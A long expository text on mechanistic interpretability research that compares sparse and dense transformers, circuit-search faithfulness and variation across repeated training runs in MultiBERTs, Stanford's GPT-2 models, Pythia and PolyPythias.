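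InterpBench models have weight distributions closer to those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr models do. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the drop in accuracy. The drops in InterpBench models followed those in an ordinarily trained network more closely than the drops in Tracr models did. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmark can rank methods, but only for networks that do one small task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models have too few features to show superposition, which is the main obstacle in language models. Researchers also can't use these models to learn what training on text tends to produce, because the models' makers chose the algorithm.

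### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI announced a different approach in November 2025, in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The network learns its own algorithms from text, but the researchers force it to use very few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the accompanying paper by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, gives the details.

The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After every training step, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and gradually falls, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can come back if it grows large enough to displace another. A milder rule leaves about a quarter of the activations nonzero. Since each neuron can read from and write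 to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, the network can't easily spread one concept over many of them.

Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks where the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could reach a target level of performance with all other components frozen at their average activations. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well.

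The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model produces. Its components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that a person could check them all.

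A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for a circuit than good performance on the examples used to find it.

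Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

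OpenAI released the weights and the circuits, and Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page lets visitors browse one of the models.

### Small circuits that may be misleading

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and one sparse model showed no advantage. But Drori found that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the model doesn't use.

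In one test, he used the search to look for a circuit that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same sentence about Leo with "is", a pattern no model would learn from stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 components for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he".

In one task, the model had to complete sentences with the right pronoun, such as "him" after "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times from different random starts, using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Of the 77 runs that performed well enough, many found a circuit that simply picks the opposite gender to the second name. That rule fails when both people have the same gender, yet the complete model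 was right on 81% of those sentences. The search therefore found different circuits in the same network depending on its random seed. A researcher who compares circuits between two training runs needs to rule out this effect before attributing differences to the training.

Drori set deleted components to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits. He also stresses that his results concern the search and are little evidence on whether sparse training is a good idea. OpenAI's correct prediction about long lists suggests that at least some of its circuits are real.

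Sparse models don't always have a single circuit for each task either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares OpenAI's released dense model with a sparse one of similar capability, which has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. On both tasks in the comparison, the sparse model still used largely different circuits when the same task was worded differently.

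Korznikov and colleagues limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can contribute at any position, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They measured how well a language model could describe a neuron and then use that description to pick out new text that activates it. The score was 0.866 for their model, 0.605 for a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 0.5 for guessing.

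Because Korznikov and colleagues know the true vectors, they could check whether a sparse autoencoder finds them. They compared it with a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas the autoencoder uses only the output. The average similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The test favors the transcoder because it has nearly the same form as the layer it imitates, so its lead could be smaller on an ordinary MLP. They released 35 models with different widths and limits on activity, along with checkpoints, but trained them all from one seed.

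### Four small models compared

Small models need little enough compute to be trained repeatedly. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four instances of a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. The instances had the same type of training data but different seeds.

The comparison rests on a quantity called susceptibility, which describes how a head relates to a particular token in a particular context. Imagine nudging the head's weights at random many times. Each nudge changes the model's average loss, its error over all text, and also its loss on this token. The susceptibility is

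χ = −Cov(change in average loss, loss on this token − average loss)

If χ is negative, nudges that make the token harder to predict tend to harm the model overall, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. If χ is positive, the head tends to work against that prediction. The model has 16 heads, so each token in context has 16 χ values. Wang, Baker and colleagues plotted the tokens so that those with similar values appear close together.

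In all four models, the tokens form a long, thin shape with the same kinds of token in roughly the same places. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase lie along one side and word endings along the other. Spaces that follow other spaces form a fin, apparently because the model counts them. The researchers found this structure by looking at the plots and don't yet know how the heads produce it.

The heads that do particular jobs differ between the models. An earlier study identified them as follows, with layers and heads counted from zero.

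| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The differences in head numbering mean little, since heads in the same layer start out interchangeable and their order is arbitrary. It is more interesting that the number of heads sharing a job also varies. Two models have a pair of induction heads and two have only one, so even here a researcher who studied a single model would have got the number wrong for half of them.

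The models also developed differently. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, a group of space tokens separated from the main body during training. Wang, Baker and colleagues did not investigate the cause and examined the other seeds less closely than the first. They judged the overall similarity mostly by eye, using plots that can distort distances. The long shape is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because in seed 1 a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation in the lists. The matching positions of the token types are better evidence that the four models have a similar internal organisation.

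### Eight training runs, three of them failures

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with nearly the same design as GPT-2 small eight times on OpenWebText, changing only the seed. He wanted to compare this ordinary model with versions that had other activation functions, and to measure how easily each could be interpreted.

Five of the eight runs ended with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, and Oskin classed them as failures. He then measured legibility, here meaning how well a neuron's weights reveal the eight tokens that activate it most. The five good models scored between 33.6% and 38.4% and the three failures between 40.7% and 49.2%, so every failed model looked easier to interpret than every good one.

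The reason is that the failed models represent less. Oskin measured how varied a layer's representations of different tokens are with the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If ten directions vary equally, PR is 10. If one direction accounts for nearly everything, PR is close to 1, however many numbers the vectors contain. Averaged over the first five layers, the good models had a PR of 98 to 107 and the failures 30 to 46. In two of the failures, one layer had fallen to about 1 or 2 out of a possible 768.

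When tokens differ along only a few directions, a neuron can tell them apart in only a few ways. Its strongest tokens are then easy to predict from its weights, but neighbouring neurons have much the same ones. On another common measure, a badly collapsed model scored 16.9 times chance, although its 1,536 neurons shared only nine distinct labels. A researcher who trained several models and kept the most legible one could easily end up with a broken one. Oskin therefore sorted the runs by quality before calculating any legibility score.

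Three failures in eight runs is a high rate, but the sample is small and comes from one training recipe. When Oskin replaced the activation function with logical operations on pairs of inputs and kept the rest of the recipe, all eight seeds succeeded. Failed runs may also look different in other models. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine seeds gave a usable model. One of the failures had more varied representations in the middle of the network than the good runs did, so checking only for collapse would have missed it. The PolyPythias, a set of repeated runs at several sizes, also include outliers.

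### Do the lessons carry over?

Induction heads are the strongest argument for studying toy models. Researchers found them in a two-layer attention-only model and then looked for them elsewhere, and Nanda reports that they were present in every model he and his colleagues had examined. But work on the indirect object circuit showed that induction heads in GPT-2 small don't always copy the next word. Researchers learned from the toy model what to look for, but not everything these heads do in a larger network.

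Evidence that sparse models resemble dense ones is weaker. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds predict mostly the same tokens poorly, but two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations from one to the other. In a sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second edit, about which lines of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The sparse models were also trained specifically to match that dense one, so the results don't show that a sparse model trained on its own would learn the same circuits.

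Another approach is to start with a dense model and make it sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this to the attention in GPT-2 and compares the most important heads before and after. The sparse model kept part of the original circuit for indirect object identification and reorganised the rest. The overlap between individual attention connections was limited but reliably above chance. The researchers expected this because they wanted a simpler mechanism rather than a faithful copy. The sparse model's circuit is therefore only a partial guide to the original GPT-2.

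*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a model in which 78% of the inputs to the MLP units are clear detectors for something in the text. Abstract concepts are still spread over many units, and more so in later layers. The researchers think conventional transformers plausibly share this structure, and others could check because the measurements also work on those models.

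Oskin tested his method on twelve models that other people had trained, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. In his own model, he could switch off everything except about eight components at the final position and still get the same next token. In the twelve others, the typical number needed ranged from two to sixteen. But two searches on the same prediction in his own model often found different sets of components, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common. So the finding that a few components are enough carries over to other models, but not which components they are or what they do. He left out the Pythia models because their attention heads and MLPs work in parallel from the same input, while his method assumes that each MLP reads what the attention heads have just written.

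## MultiBERTs and Stanford's retrained GPT-2 models

In 2021, Google researchers released 25 separately trained instances of BERT, and a Stanford team released ten of GPT-2. Other researchers could then check whether a finding was specific to one network or also held for others trained the same way, without paying for the training themselves.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018. It is an encoder, which means that it reads a whole passage at once, so each position can draw on the words after it as well as those before it. It learns by guessing hidden words in the passage. GPT-2 is a decoder, which predicts the next token and sees only the earlier ones. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT before using it, training it a little further on a task such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

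By 2021, thousands of papers had reported on BERT, mostly using a few downloadable files. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argued that such results describe an artifact (one trained network), while researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the procedure (the design, data and training method). They released 25 models trained with the same procedure but with different initial weights and data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For five of the runs, they also released 28 checkpoints each, spaced most closely in the first tenth of training. The whole collection is 68 gigabytes, small enough to store on an ordinary laptop.

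The instances have similar average scores on most standard tests but differ on individual examples. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each instance five times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two models fine-tuned from the same instance gave the same answer on 93.6% of the test examples, and two from different instances on 90.1%. The researchers also tested the models on sentences designed to defeat simple shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words have the same meaning. On these, agreement was 88.3% for models from the same instance and 81.9% for models from different instances, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the instance. A researcher with only one copy of BERT could have concluded that the training procedure handles such sentences well or badly, depending on which copy it was.

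Google's original BERT scored within the range of the new instances on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at finding answers in a text. Models trained for one million steps, as Google's was, matched the original on finding answers but scored lower on the other tasks. Models trained for two million steps closed that gap but scored higher than the original on finding answers. With only one original, nobody can tell whether Google's run was unusual or whether small differences in data and settings explain the results.

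### The multi-bootstrap

An average score over several instances and a set of test questions depends on which instances and which questions happened to be in the sample. Sellam and colleagues introduced the multi-bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty from both. An ordinary bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand, with replacement, so that some items appear twice in a draw and others not at all. The multi-bootstrap applies this to instances and questions together:

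1. Draw as many instances as there are in the sample, with replacement.
2. Draw as many questions as there are in the test, with replacement.
3. Compute the average score of the drawn instances on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this, for example, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form a 95% interval.

Suppose that four instances, A to D, answer ten questions:

| Questions | A | B | C | D |
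|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy ones | right | right | right | right |
| 4 harder ones | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 1 very hard one | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

A and B score 90%, C and D score 50%, and the average is 70%. One draw might contain A twice and C and D once each, along with six easy questions, three harder ones and the very hard one. A would then score 90% and count twice, C and D would score 60%, and the average would be 75%. Over many draws, the averages have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Redrawing only the questions gives a standard deviation of 10.5 points, because every draw then contains the same two strong and two weak instances.

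The discrepancy grows with the length of the test. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, resampling questions alone gives an interval of about 67% to 73% at its widest, and more exactly 68% to 72%. That is a fair interval for the average of these four networks, but a fifth network might resemble either A or C. Resampling both gives an interval of about 50% to 90%. When both samples are large, the squared standard deviation is approximately

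Vq / Q + Vs / S

where Q is the number of questions, S is the number of instances, Vq is the variance between questions and Vs is the variance between instances. In the example, Vq is 0.11 and Vs is 0.04. Extra questions shrink only the first term. Sellam and colleagues proved that the bootstrap reproduces the true spread as both numbers grow, so an interval from four instances is only a rough guide.

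The same reasoning applies to circuits. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, which gives a very precise result for that network. But they tested only one network, so S is 1, and Vs can't be estimated by adding more sentences.

Many studies compare an ordinary model with a modified one. If the researcher made each modified model from one of the ordinary instances, every draw should use the same instances and questions for both groups. An instance that happens to score high then raises both averages, and most of its effect cancels out of the comparison. If the two groups come from separate training runs, the researcher draws their instances separately.

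### A case study of gender bias

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias. They left each model's weights fixed, trained a small classifier on its internal representations to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about people in 60 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how far the model's answers favoured one gender. They correlated this measure with the shares of men and women in that occupation in the United States. A correlation r of zero means the model's answers have no linear relationship with those shares.

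The 25 ordinary instances had nearly the same accuracy, but their r ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, with an average of 0.423. Some of this spread came from the classifiers, since Sellam and colleagues trained five for each instance with different seeds. The standard deviation between instances was 0.11, compared with the 0.05 they would expect if only the classifier training mattered, so most of the variance came from the original training runs.

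They then tried to reduce the bias by training for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she". This lowered the average r to 0.261. Each treated model had an untreated parent, so they could use the paired method, which gave a reduction of 0.162 with p = 0.001, where p is the share of draws in which r rose instead of falling.

Next, they trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. These had an average r of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had received only the extra steps. Whether that improvement looks real depends on what is resampled:

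| Resampled | Difference in r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have shown a clear benefit from retraining, while resampling only the occupations would have given a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the full method, which resamples both, it remains unclear whether retraining helps. The 60 occupations contributed more uncertainty to this comparison than the 25 seeds, so adding occupations would probably have reduced the uncertainty more than adding training runs.

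### Stanford's ten GPT-2 models

The decoder models came from Mistral, a project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) that has no connection with the French company Mistral AI. The team trained five instances of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and five of GPT-2 medium (355 million). It trained all ten on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps, each with its own seed. The models are fully open because the team published the training code along with them.

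Stanford CRFM kept 610 checkpoints from each run, saving them as often as every ten steps at the start of training. Together they take up 22 terabytes, and at first the team could afford to host only a small part. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page now describes each checkpoint as a separate branch on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so a user can download a single one. The files for a small model take up 1.8 gigabytes and those for a medium model 4.9.

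Many early runs crashed. The Stanford team found from its logs that some numbers inside the attention heads had grown too large for the 16-bit format used in training. Other groups' software contained little-known fixes for this problem, and the team adopted two of them: computing attention scores in a 32-bit format and dividing them by the layer number. The division is part of the model's design, so software that leaves it out will run a different network from the one the team trained. Gorton met a similar problem with her ported copy of InceptionV1.

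Even with the fixes, some of the runs may have what Stanford CRFM called "structural flaws". The loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero in 16-bit training, ended up noticeably lower in some runs than in others. The team didn't know how this affected the finished models. It published the logs of all the runs, including those that failed. These logs are worth checking when one instance differs from the other four, since the difference may not be normal variation.

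The team did not compare the models' internal representations, as *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) points out. Other researchers have since compared the models' neurons.

### Matching neurons between instances

Neurons, like attention heads, have no common numbering across instances. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, matched neurons by their behaviour instead. They ran the five GPT-2 medium instances, a to e, on the same 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in model a, they computed the correlation between its activation and that of every neuron in model b and kept the highest value, then did the same with models c, d and e. Storing the activations of just two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals and calculated the correlations from those at the end.

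With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance, or because many neurons respond to the same common things. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons and again kept the highest correlation. The mixtures carry almost the same information as the originals, but no single mixture has a job of its own. The measure they used is

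excess correlation = average over b to e of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

If a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the mixtures reach 0.2 each time, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this value was above 0.5, and acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) are universal. The share is 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

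A neuron with a good match in one instance usually had one in all the others, and matching neurons tended to be at similar depths in the network. Several neurons in model a can have the same best match in model b, so the 1,253 neurons may correspond to fewer than 1,253 distinct functions. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the near-duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may respond differently to rarer inputs.

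The low share is strong evidence against relying on individual neurons when generalising from one network to another. Gurnee and colleagues chose models with the same design and training data because they expected these to be the most similar. The low share is much weaker evidence against universality itself. If networks store features in superposition, two instances could represent the same feature in different combinations of neurons, and this method would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with features from sparse autoencoders.

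### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are easier to interpret than most neurons. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The most common type responds to a single word or word fragment. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada.

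In the later layers, almost all the universal neurons directly raise or lower the scores of a recognisable group of tokens. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket. The neurons that lower scores are most active when the next token actually is from their group. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that the neurons that raise scores and those that lower them together produce a better-calibrated prediction.

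This arrangement recurred much more reliably than individual neurons did. In all five medium instances, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that suppress a group outnumber them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. A researcher who had studied only one instance could have correctly generalized this pattern to the others, but not most of the individual neurons.

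Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that writes a large vector to the residual stream with almost no direct effect on any token's score. It works through the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the scores. When the neuron adds its large vector, the rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream. If the model had only two tokens to choose from and their scores fell from 4 and 2 to 2 and 1, the probability of the first would drop from 88% to 73%. The neuron can therefore make the model less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. Another neuron writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more confident.

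Another group of neurons can switch attention heads off. A head's attention always adds up to one, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token, which in a typical head contributes about 19 times less than other tokens. Some neurons reduce a particular head's output by pushing its attention towards the first token.

Gurnee and colleagues also call these roles universal, but they tested them on fewer networks. They demonstrated the confidence neurons in one medium and one small instance, and the neurons that switch attention heads off in one medium instance. Their results show that training can produce such neurons, but not that it usually does.

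### When universal neurons form

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the checkpoints to follow the neurons through training. They compared the five small instances after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 steps. The share of universal neurons rose a little, whichever threshold they chose:

| Training steps | Above 0.6 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
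| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues reported. Nandan and colleagues compared model a with one other model at a time, so a neuron could count as universal without having good matches in all four. They also used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

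They conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their data show only that most of the increase had happened by a quarter of the way through training. They didn't look at any earlier checkpoint, although the Stanford team had saved many. Someone could use those checkpoints to find out whether universal neurons appear gradually or in a short burst, as induction heads do.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The middle layers were less stable. If the label were assigned at random, only about 6% would keep it, so the correlations reflect a lasting property of these neurons.

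Nandan and colleagues also set the output of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, by far the most in the first layer. Removing non-universal neurons changed very little. But they describe this comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the total. Removing that many neurons from GPT-2 small would probably have a large effect, since Wang and colleagues found that it prefers the wrong name without its later MLPs. The result would be more plausible if the comparison group were a sample of the same size as the universal group, but Nandan and colleagues don't report matching the two. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter, but it is poor evidence of how much more they matter than others.

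### How the two suites score

Both suites meet the criterion of multiple instances, which GPT-2 small fails, and both are small enough for a university group to use.

| | MultiBERTs | Stanford GPT-2 small | Stanford GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | encoder | decoder | decoder |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Instances | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Instances with checkpoints | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checkpoints per instance | 28 | 610 | 610 |

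MultiBERTs is the better suite for measuring how much a result varies between training runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* describes work from 2023 that used five of the runs to follow part of a task's internal representation through training. The main drawback is that BERT is an encoder, while almost all current language models are decoders. The indirect object circuit, for instance, gathers information at the last word to predict the next one. BERT doesn't predict a next word, so MultiBERTs can't show how often training produces name movers. Each seed also changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so the suite can't show which of the two causes a difference.

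The Stanford models are closer to what interpretability researchers study. The five small ones are near-copies of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, so they are a natural place to look for the indirect object circuit and trace how it forms. But five models are a small sample for estimating how common something is, and two sizes are not enough to show whether a difference between them is part of a trend. For example, the share of universal neurons fell from 4.16% in the small model to about 1.3% in the medium one, and nobody knows what happens in a larger model.

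Both releases use old designs, from 2018 and 2019, and even GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards. They stayed useful for years because few similar releases existed. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers still lacked the resources to study variation between training runs, particularly for decoders, so they released the PolyPythias, which add nine new seeds at each of five sizes.

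## Pythia and PolyPythias, from one run per size to ten

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models and data, built the Pythia suite for studying how language models change with size and during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had considered training each model several times but decided against it because of the cost. Two years later, some of them extended the suite with the PolyPythias, repeated runs of the smaller models, which cost far less to train.

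### One run per size on the same text

Pythia began with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them on the Pile, its public collection of mostly English text, using the same batches in the same order for every model. Each run lasted 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens in total. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every 1,000 steps. EleutherAI also published a script that reconstructs the batches, so researchers can read the text a model was trained on between any two checkpoints. None of the other suites that Biderman and colleagues surveyed had more than 30 public checkpoints for every model. EleutherAI later added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters because interpretability researchers had asked for smaller ones.

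Biderman and colleagues valued consistency over performance, so they used one design for all sizes. In every model, the attention heads and MLPs work in parallel, which was not generally recommended for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. To the researchers' surprise, the small models did as well as comparable models without this feature.

The fixed order of the training text makes unusually well-controlled experiments possible. In one, the Pythia researchers went back to a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining 7% of the text, and finished the run again. The models then scored lower on two tests of gender bias. Since nothing else in the training text changed, the pronouns almost certainly caused the difference. In another experiment, the researchers found that the order of the text made little difference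 to what the models memorised, although they had expected the models to memorise more of the text from late in training.

The drawback of a shared order is that eight sizes showing the same pattern are not eight independent tests, because something in that order could have produced the pattern in all of them. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about things that occur often in the training text. These models all saw the text in the same order, so nobody can tell from these runs whether the change would have come at a different step with another order.

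EleutherAI also trained each size on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. These models can't serve as second runs of the originals, because their training data is different. The deduplicated Pile is also shorter, at 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times.

### What repeated runs cost

A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

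C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, describe this formula as a simplifying assumption that most research on scaling makes.

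Ten runs of the 410M model take about 34% as much computation as one run of the 12B model. The 410M model has 405 million parameters and is trained on 300 billion tokens, so one run takes about 6 × 405 million × 300 billion, or 7.3 × 10²⁰, operations. One run of the 12B model takes 2.1 × 10²². Based on the A100 GPU hours that EleutherAI recorded, the ratio is 35%.

| Size | Layers | Heads per layer | Operations per run (10²⁰) | A100-hours per run | Instances |
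|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | – | 10 |
| 31M | 6 | 8 | 0.55 | – | 10 |
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 510 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 2.9 | 1,030 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 7.3 | 2,540 | 10 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 18 | 4,830 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 25 | 7,120 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 50 | 14,240 | 1 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 123 | 33,500 | 1 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 213 | 72,300 | 1 |

The last column counts models trained on the standard Pile, including the PolyPythias.

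Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, which they called "ruinously expensive". Training the original eight sizes once took 136,070 A100-hours, so 25 repetitions would take 3.4 million hours. If the estimate covers one version of the data, it implies a price of about three dollars an hour. The 12B model accounts for more than half of those hours, and the three smallest models together for only 3%. Cost was a good reason not to repeat the whole suite, but 25 runs of each of the three smallest models would have cost about 300,000 dollars at the same price, so it was a much weaker reason not to repeat those.

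Most of the parameters in the smallest models are in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so the models' names give a poor idea of how large their layers are. The layers of the 14M model contain only 1.2 million parameters, compared with 302 million in the 410M model. A researcher who looks for circuits in both models is therefore comparing layers that differ in size by a factor of about 250, although the names imply a factor of about 30.

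### What changes with the seed

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new instances at each of the five smallest sizes, changing only the seed and keeping Pythia's code, settings and dataset. They saved the same 154 checkpoints from each run, nearly 7,000 in all. By the formula above, the 45 runs together needed about half the computation of one 12B run. Counting the original runs, Pythia now has ten instances at each of these sizes, twice as many per size as Stanford's GPT-2 models, but with fewer checkpoints per run.

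A seed fixes the initial weights and what van der Wal and colleagues call the batch composition. The training software shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length. With another seed, a document gets different neighbours and the cuts fall in different places, so the sequences differ in content as well as order. Each run also probably misses different documents, since it uses only 300 billion of the standard Pile's about 334 billion tokens. EleutherAI published the shuffled order for every seed, so researchers can trace these differences.

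Six extra runs, available only at 160M, separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, which the MultiBERTs can't do. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card, three of them keep the original initial weights and change the data order, and the other three keep the order and change the weights. If, say, the number of induction heads varied as much among the runs with new weights as among ordinary seeds, but hardly at all among those with a new order, the initial weights would be the likely cause. With only three runs of each kind plus the original, researchers could detect a large difference but not a small one.

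### Agreement on test questions

Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice tests at many checkpoints and compared each new instance with the original, which they call seed 0. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If both models choose each of four options equally often, pₑ is 25%. Agreement on 77.5% of the questions then gives a κ of 0.7, and agreement on 62.5% gives 0.5.

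On two sets of science questions, κ rose to about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. The models agreed most when they had only just begun to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all start out with the same wrong answers. This is plausible because models at that stage rely heavily on word frequency, which is nearly the same in every run.

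A κ of 0.5 is much higher than equal skill alone would produce. The original 410M model answers 52% of the questions correctly on one of these tests. If two such models got questions right independently of each other and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 35% of the questions, for a κ of 0.13. But even at 0.5, two models with similar scores give different answers to many questions. Two finished models trained from different seeds agree about as well as a model's final answers agree with its own answers from steps 1,000 to 10,000, in the first tenth of training, where κ was also about 0.5.

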